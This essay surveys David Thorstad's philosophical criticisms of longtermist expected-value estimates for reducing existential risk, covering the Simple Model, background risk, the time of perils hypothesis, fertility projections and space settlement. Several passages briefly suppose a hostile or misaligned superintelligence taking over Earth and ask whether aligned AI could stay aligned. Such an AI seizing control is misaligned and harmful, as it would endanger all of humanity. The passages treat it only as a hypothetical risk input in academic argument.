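# Philosophers' criticisms of the expected-value case for reducing existential risk

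## How the value of reducing existential risk is calculated

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Some philosophers think that reducing these risks does far more good than we would estimate by counting only the people now alive. The idea goes back at least to Derek Parfit, who held in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed ninety-nine percent of humanity. Later writers have stressed the future lives that extinction would prevent, and Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have estimated how many there could be. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and formerly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has argued in a series of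 papers that these estimates are far too high.

The calculation combines expected value with the total view of population ethics. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives. On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives, so a good life in the year 5000 counts for as much as a good life today. The value of reducing extinction risk is therefore the reduction in the probability of extinction multiplied by the expected number of future lives if humanity survives.

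One can dispute the ethics of the expected-value case by arguing that there is no reason to create happy people, that long shots should not decide what to do, or that future welfare should be discounted. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists such replies and sets them aside, partly for tactical reasons. By his account, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that early asteroid detection saved future lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. Denying the value of extra lives might defeat even that figure, but a moderate aversion to risk probably won't, so it is better to check the figure first. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, likewise accepts expected value and the total view, in the hope of persuading people who hold both. The remaining dispute is over the model's assumptions about how long humanity will last, how many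 people there will be, and how much of that an act today can change. For simplicity, his models also treat every existential catastrophe as extinction.

### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021, republished in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025), Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. They imagine a society deciding how to spend money on any cause it likes, and they count everything after roughly the next hundred years as the far future. Their thesis holds for this society if some way of spending the money does much more expected good after those hundred years than the best alternative does within them.

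As their near-term benchmark, they use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper bound on how much good money can do in the short run, though they admit that some speculative project might do better. They exclude the long-run effects of bednets from the comparison.

Calculating the far-future value of reducing existential risk requires an estimate of the expected number of future lives. If humanity stays on Earth, lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species (a million years, or 10,000 centuries), and has ten billion lives per century, there will be 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives. Settling the Solar System raises the figure to 10^27 even without digital minds, and settling the Milky Way raises it to 10^36. An expected number is a probability-weighted average, so the largest scenarios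 dominate it. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average, while a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years multiplies the Earthbound figure by a hundred.

Greaves and MacAskill settle on 10^24 as their main estimate, and think any reasonable estimate is at least that high. For readers who don't want the argument to hang on tiny credences in science-fiction scenarios they add two smaller numbers. The low estimate, 10^18, is what someone gets by giving the Solar System scenario a one-in-a-billion chance and ignoring everything larger. The restricted estimate, 10^14, is the Earthbound figure, with no credence at all in space settlement or digital minds. (Demographers' forecasts cast doubt even on that one, which is a separate objection.)

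A vast future is no help if the effects of present acts fade with time. Greaves and MacAskill accept that many effects do fade. Extinction is different, because a world without humans stays that way, and a world with humans can also stay that way for a very long time. An act that changes the odds between two such lasting states therefore keeps its effect. They price several acts of this kind, in expected lives per $100:

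| Use of the money | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at 1–10%. For the AI row, they use 0.1% over the coming century, which they call highly conservative. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce this probability by at least 1% of its value. One percent of 0.1% is 10^-5, and $1 billion is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10^-12. Multiplying that by 10^24, 10^18 or 10^14 future lives gives a trillion, a million or a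 hundred expected lives per $100.

In the right-hand column, the figure for bednets is 0.025 lives. The asteroid survey exceeds that, but most of that work is done. Further asteroid detection falls far short, and pandemic preparedness falls just short. For a reader who rejects space settlement and digital minds, the case therefore depends on AI safety, whose inputs have the weakest support in the paper. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The figure of 1% per billion dollars is their own judgment. It also depends on how neglected the field was when they wrote, when the one major foundation with a focus on it was spending under $30 million a year. But the estimate for AI safety is a hundred lives, 4,000 times the bednet figure, so it would still be higher even if the inputs overstated it by a factor of a thousand.

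### The Simple Model

Multiplying 10^-12 by 10^14 is legitimate only if humanity can expect about 10^14 further lives after surviving this century. That expectation depends on the risks humanity will face in every later century. Thorstad's main tool is a model that includes those risks in the calculation. The model, which he uses in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), builds on work by Thomas Adamczewski and by Toby Ord, who is among the best-known advocates of reducing existential risk.

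The Simple Model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)^2, and so on. If a century's value counts only when humanity reaches the end of it, the expected value of the whole future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by 1 − r. A series like that has a finite sum:

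V = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four times as much as one century, and if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much. The model allows for an endless future, but this hardly matters when the risk is high, because humanity almost certainly won't survive to enjoy it.

Now suppose somebody can cut this century's risk by a fraction f of itself, from r to (1 − f)r, while leaving the risk in later centuries alone. This is a relative reduction. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival secures the present century, worth v, and also a future that looks the same as before from that point on, worth v(1 − r)/r. Those two add up to v/r. So the value of the act is

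f × r × v/r = fv

The risk, r, cancels out. When r is higher, cutting it by a tenth removes more danger, but the future this saves is shorter, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Since f cannot exceed one, even eliminating all risk for a hundred years is worth only v, or one extra century.

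An act that removes a trillionth of this century's existential risk has a trillionth of the value of a century, and *High risk, low reward* points out that lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more. This counts against what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value.

It may be fairer to compare reductions of the same number of percentage points than reductions by the same fraction, since going from 20% to 10% is presumably harder than going from 2% to 1%. If f now stands for the size of this absolute reduction, the chance of survival rises by f. Survival is still worth v/r, so the value of the act is fv/r. A one-point cut is therefore worth a hundred times less in a world with 20% risk per century than in a world with 0.2%. Thorstad calls the view that risk this century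 is very high "existential risk pessimism", and uses 20% as an illustrative figure. Ord's estimate is one in six. People who hold such views usually take them to strengthen the case for acting, but on the Simple Model they make no difference if reductions are fractional and weaken the case if reductions are absolute.

Greaves and MacAskill's AI figure is an absolute reduction, so it fits straight into the second formula. Neither side has published the following sum; it merely combines their numbers. Let v be ten billion lives, the Earthbound population per century, and let r be 20%. Then $100 spent on AI safety is worth

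10^-12 × 10^10 / 0.2 = 0.05 lives

against 100 on the restricted estimate and 0.025 for bednets. AI safety still wins, by a factor of two. A fifth of the 0.05 consists of lives in the present century, so the entire remaining future contributes 0.04.

The 2,000-fold difference between 100 and 0.05 comes entirely from the expected number of centuries, since both calculations use Greaves and MacAskill's spending assumptions and their figure for AI risk. If humanity survives this century and faces a constant risk of r per century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting the present one. At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate uses ten thousand centuries, which in this model would require a risk of 0.01% per century.

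This combination of inputs is unfavorable to AI safety, though, because it puts AI risk at a cautious 0.1% and leaves 19.9% for everything else. Few pessimists divide the risk that way. Someone who thought AI accounted for half of a 20% risk, and who kept the 1% reduction per billion dollars, would get an absolute reduction of 10^-10 per $100 and a value of five lives, two hundred times the bednet figure. A high total risk lowers the value of AI safety work, but the value rises again if AI accounts for a large share of that risk. The Simple Model rules out the trillion figure but doesn't establish that bednets are a better use of money.

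### Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point

The r in the Simple Model is a period risk, the chance of catastrophe within one century. Bostrom's best-known figure, from 2013, instead concerns cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe at any point in humanity's future. He imagined humanity staying on Earth for another billion years at a population of one billion, which makes about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) would be worth at least a hundred million lives (10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8).

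Thorstad asks what the 10^-8 is a probability of. To gain a 10^-8 chance of all those lives, an act must add 10^-8 to the probability that humanity gets through the entire billion years. That is a cut in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. With a constant period risk r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, and here N is ten million. After the act, humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years must be at least 10^-8, so

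(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^-8

Taking logarithms shows that r can be at most about 18.4 divided by ten million, or 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad's preprint gives 1.6, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at fifteen to twenty percent. From there it would have to fall by a factor of about a hundred thousand and stay down, which is hard to call a tiny reduction. Thorstad adds that people today may be able to lower the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but have little influence over the risk in the millionth.

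Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's claim is "not strictly speaking false" but calls it misleading. Even this weaker criticism assumes constant risk. When Eevee and Thorstad (2023) posted the blog version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Dan Keys suggested splitting the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion years. An act that raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years from 1% to 1.01% then adds 10^-8 to the chance of lasting a billion, without reducing risk in distant centuries. Thorstad answered that a constant rate can stand in for an average so long as risk does not vary much between centuries, and that anyone who expects risk to fall steeply should say why, given that it is driven by technology, which is advancing fast.

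Keys's numbers support the idea of a modest intervention, but not Bostrom's total. If an act lowers the risk over the next thousand years by 10^-8, and survivors have only a 0.01% chance of reaching the billion-year future, the act saves an expected ten thousand of that future's lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

Ord also replied, in comments on the forum post of *Three mistakes*. He agreed that surviving for a billion years requires a very low level of risk, around one in a billion per year, and noted that the nautilus has survived for about 500 million years. He argued that there only has to be some chance, say one in a million, that risk will fall that low or lower, and that the intervention need not cause the fall. This seems right as a point about where expected value comes from. But a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 lives is an expected ten billion lives, so a 10^-8 cut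 in near-term risk is then worth a hundred lives. Getting back to a hundred million requires either a much higher chance of lasting safety, which Ord believes there is, or the larger futures in space that Bostrom left out to be conservative.

This criticism applies less to Greaves and MacAskill. They also use the example of a millionth of a percentage point, but they describe it as a reduction in near-term risk and multiply it by an expected number of lives. On their restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, the reduction saves an expected one million. They do not confuse period risk with cumulative risk here. But the result holds only if 10^14 is a true expectation that already accounts for the dangers of later centuries. That figure implies that humanity will last an expected ten thousand centuries, which is hard to reconcile with a risk that stays at 20%.

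Ord also objected to the word "mistakes" in Thorstad's title, which alludes to Parfit's chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". Parfit criticised principles built into common-sense morality, whereas Thorstad, Ord wrote, accepts his opponents' moral mathematics and disputes their empirical assumptions about risk and population. That looks correct, and Thorstad's own description of good criticism is similar. In a later forum comment, he advised another writer that the most interesting divisions are "not elementary mistakes about multiplication" but lie in substantive questions about probabilities, utilities and decision theories.

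The mathematics of the Simple Model is largely undisputed. Ord agreed in the comments that if risk stays high, the expected benefit of avoiding near-term extinction drops from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", a point he had also made in his book *The Precipice*. But he thought that risk staying high was the more contentious assumption. Another reader asked him why, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

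## Estimating how risk will change over the centuries

Most estimates of the value of reducing existential risk cover one danger at a time. But preventing a pandemic secures a long future for humanity only if nothing else ends it later. Thorstad calls the other dangers background risk and argues that omitting them has made some well-known estimates far too favorable.

### Biosecurity with background risk

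In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what the world would gain by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They supposed that the money would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its value, and that such a catastrophe would destroy 10^16 years of human life (ten billion people for a million years). If b is the chance of a biological catastrophe per century, the cost per life-year is

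$250 billion / (0.01 × b × 10^16)

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated b in three ways. In their Model 2, b is between 1.6 and 80 in a million, so the program would cost $31 to $1,600 per life-year saved. They judged it cost-effective because many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

Thorstad objects that they estimated the danger and the length of the future separately, when a more dangerous world has a shorter future. Let r again be the total risk per century, of which b is only a part. Cutting b by 1% in every century then adds

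10^12 × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

life-years, where 10^12 is the number of life-years in one century. Since b is tiny, the denominator is close to r^2. If the cut lasts only for the present century, which Thorstad considers more realistic, the gain shrinks to 10^12 × 0.01b / r. The results for Model 2 are:

| Assumptions | Cost per life-year |
| --- | --- |
| As first published | $31 to $1,600 |
| Total risk 1%, cut in every century | $30 to $1,500 |
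| Total risk 1%, cut in this century only | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Total risk 20%, cut in every century | $12,500 to $625,000 |
| Total risk 20%, cut in this century only | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Thorstad derives a benchmark of about $100 per life-year from the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities. The cost in the final row is at least 600 times that benchmark. It is about 2,000 times the published cost, as in the AI example, because a 20% risk again leaves five expected centuries instead of ten thousand. The second row hardly differs from the first because two changes offset each other. A 1% risk shortens the future a hundredfold, but the program now lowers risk in each of the hundred centuries that remain.

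Model 2 is the least favorable of the three, and it fits badly with a total risk of 20%, since its biological risk is at most 0.008%. In Model 1, biological risk is 0.5% to 2% per century, and the cost is $250 to $1,000 per life-year even on the assumptions of the final row. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next century. With that figure, the same formula gives about $170 per life-year, close to the benchmark. So background risk removes the program's huge advantage over global health, but the program is very poor value only if biological risk is also very small.

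### Growth in value and lasting reductions in risk

The Simple Model assumes that every century has the same value and that an act today affects only this century's risk. *High risk, low reward* relaxes both assumptions to test whether a pessimist about risk can still assign astronomical value to reducing it.

Later centuries might be worth more than ours, because they contain more people or better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r^2. At 20% risk per century, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth, compared with 0.1v without growth. At 0.2% risk, the same cut is worth 50v with linear growth and about 50,000v with quadratic growth. Growth therefore raises the value of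 the cut far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists. The same is true of cubic growth, which might describe a civilization settling space in all directions at a fixed speed. A 10% cut is then worth 60.5v at 20% risk and about 75 million v at 0.2%.

Exponential growth, however, can make the expected value of the future infinite despite a 20% risk per century. This requires growth of at least 25% per century, which is only about 0.2% a year. Thorstad replies that no exponential growth can continue indefinitely. At 2.1% growth a year, for example, income per person would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

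Value might also jump instead of growing smoothly. High risk limits how many centuries we can expect, but not how many people could live in each. Suppose humanity filled the Solar System after ten centuries, at Greaves and MacAskill's capacity of 10^19 lives per century, and faced 20% risk in every century. Reducing this century's risk by 10^-12, as $100 does in the AI example, would still save about five million expected lives. The case for reducing risk can therefore hold even if risk stays high, provided it is reasonable to expect such a population within a few centuries.

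Thorstad also considers an act that lowers risk by the fraction f in every future century, perhaps by founding an institution that never decays. Its value is f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by 10% in every century is worth five-ninths of one century, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45 centuries. He concludes that the pessimist's best option is to suppose that risk will fall for other reasons.

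### The time of perils

According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilizations discover how to destroy themselves and only some learn restraint in time.

Suppose that risk is r for the next N centuries and r_l in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

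fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

V_SAFE is the value of the future once the danger has passed, which by the Simple Model's formula is v(1 − r_l)/r_l. The first part of the sum covers the perilous centuries and can never exceed v, so the second part decides whether the act has astronomical value. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century (f × r) by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries, (1 − r)^(N−1), and by the value of what follows. With r at 20%, Thorstad gives these values for a 10% relative cut:

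| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The preprint's text gives the 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the table and the formula both give 16.) The value is large only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend to someone with the same chance each day this year. The first person should try hard to survive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

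If the perilous period is short enough, a higher estimate of present risk makes it more valuable to reduce that risk by a given percentage, because r(1 − r)^(N−1) increases with r until r reaches 1/N. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, a 10% cut is worth 160v when present risk is 20%, but only about 20v when it is 2%. Pessimism about this century therefore strengthens the case for action, as long as it doesn't extend to many later centuries.

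### Reasons to expect risk to fall

Thorstad thinks the pessimists' own reasoning suggests that risk will rise, since the technology they blame for present risk will presumably become more powerful. In the 2022 version of his paper, he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". In the later version, he claims only that three arguments for it are inconclusive.

One of these arguments appeals to wisdom. Sagan thought we had become powerful without becoming wise, and Ord treats humanity as a single agent in its infancy that may acquire patience, prudence and unity as it grows up. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon, or how it would reduce risk so drastically. He accepts that unity should help, since a country that protects only its own citizens will spend too little on preventing extinction. But if a country with 5% of the world's people began to care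 about everybody, its stake in survival would grow only twentyfold, while a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. Some governments have shown patience by appointing commissioners for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The objection about missing detail seems fair. The twentyfold figure is less convincing, because risk could fall by more than the stake rises. If one or two technologies pose most of the danger, a united world that controlled them might become much safer without giving up much.

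In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument that existential risk could eventually fall, which Thorstad considers one of the best. His model divides the economy into a consumption sector, whose output raises existential risk, and a safety sector, whose output lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, and they have more to lose if the world ends. A society that allocates its resources optimally will therefore move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and pollution is supposed to follow one as countries get richer. Aschenbrenner added that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

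Thorstad replies that consumption drives climate change, but that pessimists worry mainly about AI and engineered pathogens, where the danger comes from technology itself. In the model, technology is instead an input to both sectors, so the proofs don't carry over. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord himself thinks that developing one would be a mistake. Finally, real societies don't allocate resources optimally. Safety benefits everyone, so each country would like the others to pay for it.

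Aschenbrenner's later work with the economist Philip Trammell partly answers the first of these points. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) treat technology as the source of danger and argue that faster progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs, partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. They make an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures and for cases where the acceleration itself adds enough risk. In a December 2025 version, they add that if any risky technology already exists, stagnation is dangerous too, and progress can bring technical solutions sooner. This is a good answer to the complaint about consumption. But bad policy remains a problem for the Kuznets curve, which depends on a planner who spends more on safety as wealth grows. Growth could also lower total risk without bringing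 it down to 0.01% per century within a few centuries.

The third argument is that a species living on many planets is hard to kill. Thorstad agrees that space settlement would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth would be unlikely to spare a colony on Mars, and people determined to infect everyone on Earth might manage to infect Mars too. Settlements many light-years apart would have years of warning, but we probably won't have them for millennia. If the risk is 20% per century, we would almost certainly be extinct by then. A Mars colony might still help against accidents, such as a laboratory leak, which Thorstad's examples of deliberate attack don't address.

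### AI as the end of the perilous period

A fourth argument is that advanced AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, writing that the questions it raises are too hard to address in the paper. This is a large omission, because many longtermists who expect risk to fall do so for this reason.

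Thorstad explained himself on the podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, saying that nobody had defended the claim in a paper and that the longest discussion he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. He said that in replying he would be "fighting speculation with speculation". In October 2025, he told Jacob Haimes, host of the *Into AI Safety* podcast, that he doubts AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far exceed human intelligence. These doubts are relevant to how soon an AI could police all other dangers, but someone could share them and still expect AI to make the world much safer over a century or two.

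Bernard (2023) gave a longer treatment in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, though its purpose was to list what the argument needs, not to defend it. Bernard broke the AI version of the argument into 18 premises. Some concern the current danger, the value of the future, or the moral theory. Five concern the fall in risk: aligned AI can solve the other existential risks, it can stop any misaligned AI that comes later, it stays aligned indefinitely, no bad actor ever controls it, and no unforeseen danger defeats it.

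Bernard thought it reasonable to have a low credence in the whole argument, perhaps below 1%. To illustrate, he calculated that 18 independent premises would have a 0.00038% chance of all being true if each were 50% likely, and a 0.56% chance if each were 75% likely. He warned that the premises are not independent. For example, an AI capable of preventing pandemics is more likely to be capable of stopping a rival AI. An expected-value calculation also does not need all 18 premises at once, since several belong in other parts of it. The five premises about falling risk have a joint probability of about 3% if each is 50% likely and they are treated as independent.

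### Small credences in a safe future

The main reply to Thorstad, which extends Ord's point about Bostrom's billion years, is that the expected-value case requires only some credence in the time of perils hypothesis, not belief in it.

In the running AI example, suppose that two perilous centuries at 20% risk are followed by a risk of 0.01%. Each $100 then saves

10^-12 × 0.8 × 9,999 × 10^10 ≈ 80 lives

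which is close to the 100 on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Someone who gives this future a credence of only 1% gets 0.8 lives from it, about thirty times the bednet figure. Thorstad can show that each argument for falling risk has gaps without coming near to justifying a credence low enough to cancel this advantage.

The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If there are twenty perilous centuries instead of two, the same future yields about 1.4 lives, and 1% credence in it adds only 0.014 lives, fewer than bednets save. The reply also strengthens the case for some interventions more than others. With 1% credence in the safe future after two perilous centuries, and constant 20% risk otherwise, the biosecurity program costs about $15 to $60 per life-year on Model 1 but $3,700 to $184,000 on Model 2. If biological risk is as small as Model 2 implies, even being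 certain of the safe future only brings the cost back to roughly what Millett and Snyder-Beattie first published.

Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that 1% is too cautious, and that we could reasonably give 5 or 10% to the possibility that something will secure our long-term survival, whether a benign superintelligence, space settlement or a development nobody has foreseen. He admits that this is a subjective judgment. More importantly, he argues that some of the dangers don't fit a constant rate of extinction. Nuclear war is a risk for as long as the weapons exist, so the chance that it happens accumulates over time. The arrival of superintelligence is more like a one-time risk. It may turn out to be impossible, or we may survive the transition, and in either case much of the danger need not recur.

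Rendall also argues that uncertainty about the rate matters even if the rate is constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. If we give each view equal weight and take Ng's rate to be 0.01%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. Using the average of the two rates would give 0.4%. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the lower rate is correct.

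We can do the same averaging in the Simple Model, but it doesn't always raise the value of reducing risk. Suppose we think a constant risk of 20% per century and a constant risk of 0.2% are equally likely. An act that lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points becomes much more valuable, because the expected number of centuries is now about 250 instead of five, and $100 in the AI example saves 2.5 lives. But an act that removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk there is has the value fv at both rates, so its average value is also fv. The safer world doesn't raise that average because it has little risk to remove. To raise the value of fractional reductions, the pessimist needs some credence in a world that is dangerous now and safe later.

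In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, uncertainty of this kind has a very large effect. As Thorstad describes the model, humanity starts settling the stars after a thousand years and expands at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on preventing extinction during those thousand years with spending it on global health. Preventing extinction does more good if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Tarsney also allows for uncertainty about that risk. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so the value of survival is roughly proportional to 1/r^4, where r is the later risk per century. If the risk is ten times lower, survival is worth ten thousand times more. So a 1% credence in a risk one-tenth of the threshold makes preventing extinction about a hundred times better than global health, even if the other 99% contributes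 nothing.

Thorstad accepts that a small credence can preserve much of the value, and calls his answer "shedding zeros". At almost every talk, he says, someone points out that they could give his argument considerable weight and remain a longtermist. Thorstad replies that they may be able to make each concession separately and remain a longtermist, but not all of them together. His planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, will combine many moderate objections for this reason. He also thinks that the disagreement about the time of perils comes down to priors. Before hearing evidence, he finds a permanent fall in risk by several orders of magnitude wildly implausible, and his opponents do not. Both sides agree that there isn't much evidence.

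How well this strategy works depends on the initial estimate of how many people will live in the future. On the restricted estimate, 1% credence in the safe future leaves AI safety spending about thirty times better than bednets. That advantage would disappear if the future population were a tenth as large and the spending a quarter as effective. An initial estimate of 10^24 future lives is ten orders of magnitude larger, so the advantage would survive much larger reductions.

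## Estimating future population and the chance of catastrophe

Greaves and MacAskill estimate 10^14 future lives by multiplying the number of people Earth can support by the time humanity might last. Thorstad objects that this measures capacity, and that nobody is trying to fill the Earth to capacity. Until a few centuries ago, the difference between capacity and actual population hardly mattered, because populations grew until food ran short. Today richer countries tend to have fewer children. Thorstad told the podcast hosts Pierson and Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, that what matters now is how many children people want.

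### What demographers expect

The average woman had more than five children in 1965 and has about 2.3 now. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself, and most developed countries have been well below that for decades. The demographers Thorstad cites expect the world's population to stop growing by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then shrink.

The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears work out where this could lead in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the 2025 volume that Greaves and colleagues edited. If fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, they project only 20 to 30 billion more births, ever. A rough calculation gives a similar number. At 1.66, each generation is about 0.81 times the size of the one before. About 130 million babies are born each year, or four billion in a generation of thirty years, so the total is

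4 billion / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 21 billion

Even at a fertility rate of 1.8, the highest that Geruso and Spears try, the total is only about thirty billion. But the same formula gives more than 150 billion at a rate of 2.0, and at replacement the sum has no limit. The projection of a small total therefore depends on the rate staying clearly below replacement for good, but not on its exact value.

In the AI example, $100 lowers the probability of extinction by 10^-12. With 20 to 30 billion future lives, that saves 0.02 to 0.03 lives, about the same as bednets. (The eight billion people now alive, whom extinction would also kill, add 0.008.)

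This is about 4,000 times less than the 100 lives on the restricted estimate. Background risk of 20% per century reduced the same figure 2,000-fold, but the two reductions overlap, so multiplying them to conclude that AI safety is eight million times less valuable than Greaves and MacAskill thought would be a mistake. If births halve every century, which is roughly what a rate of 1.66 implies, half of all future births happen in the next hundred years, and later catastrophes would prevent few births. Adding a 20% risk to a projection of 25 billion births lowers the AI figure only from 0.025 to 0.021. This overlap is a problem for Thorstad's strategy of "shedding zeros", since some of his objections remove the same zeros.

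Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in another chapter of the volume, use standard population models to argue that preventing extinction isn't uniquely valuable. If a population always grows back to capacity, a war that kills a tenth of humanity doesn't change the number of people in the year 3000. If it doesn't grow back, every later generation is about a tenth smaller because the dead leave no descendants, so the war prevents about a tenth as many future lives as extinction would. According to Thorstad, they conclude that wars and famines in the coming decades could have an effect within one or two orders of magnitude of extinction's.

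The same reasoning applies to bednets. At a fertility rate of 1.66, saving a child from malaria adds about five lives, counting the child and all later descendants, so $100 of bednets would save or create 0.13 lives, five times the AI figure. Greaves and MacAskill leave out such effects. Parents who expect fewer of their children to die may also choose to have fewer, which would reduce the number of lives added. Still, if population projections are this low, the long-run effects of ordinary life-saving are not negligible compared with those of preventing extinction.

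### Could the population recover?

Some groups have many more children than average, and if their descendants do the same, these groups will eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad gives three reasons to doubt that this will happen. Fertility is falling quickly even in the highest-fertility groups, children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size, and a small group would need many centuries to become a large share of humanity, during which its customs could change.

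The third reason is weak when the projection runs for two thousand years. A group that kept an average of 2.5 children per woman would grow more than 700-fold in a thousand years, so a million people would become over 700 million. Geruso and Spears's total is right only if no group anywhere sustains this rate. Perhaps none will, but that is a strong assumption to make about such a long period.

Others hope that technology will make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility fell even as washing machines, disposable diapers, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours arrived. This is a good reason not to expect further conveniences to raise fertility much, but it is less relevant to digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out of his population estimates. He grants that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer than humans would to filling the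 available space. Anyone who counts such minds as people and thinks we may create them has little reason to accept a limit of thirty billion.

### Settling space more slowly

Even people who expect humanity to spread through the galaxy may overestimate how quickly it will. Thorstad makes this point with the settlement model from Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022). In that model, a million dollars spent on global health buys 10,000 years of healthy life, and each settled star yields 5% as much welfare as Earth does now. If humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is the better use of the money when the later risk is below 0.000135 per year.

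The model assumes that settlers move on from each star immediately. Thorstad supposes instead that a colony takes a thousand years to become so crowded that people want to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. Humanity then expands at 0.5% of the speed of light. With nothing else changed, the threshold falls to 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.145% per century.

Slowing expansion twentyfold reduces the number of stars reached by any given date 8,000-fold, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. At the old risk threshold, with slower expansion, global health does about 5,000 times more good than preventing extinction. (Thorstad's preprint gives 500, but the formula gives the larger number.) The threshold falls only about ninefold, because a lower risk gives settlers much more time to spread. If someone has a 1% credence that the later risk is 0.01%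 per century, preventing extinction is about 400 times better than global health, even with slow settlement.

Slower settlement weakens the longtermist case much less than falling fertility does. Tarsney concludes that the case looks robust for someone who maximizes expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities, though on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on such probabilities.

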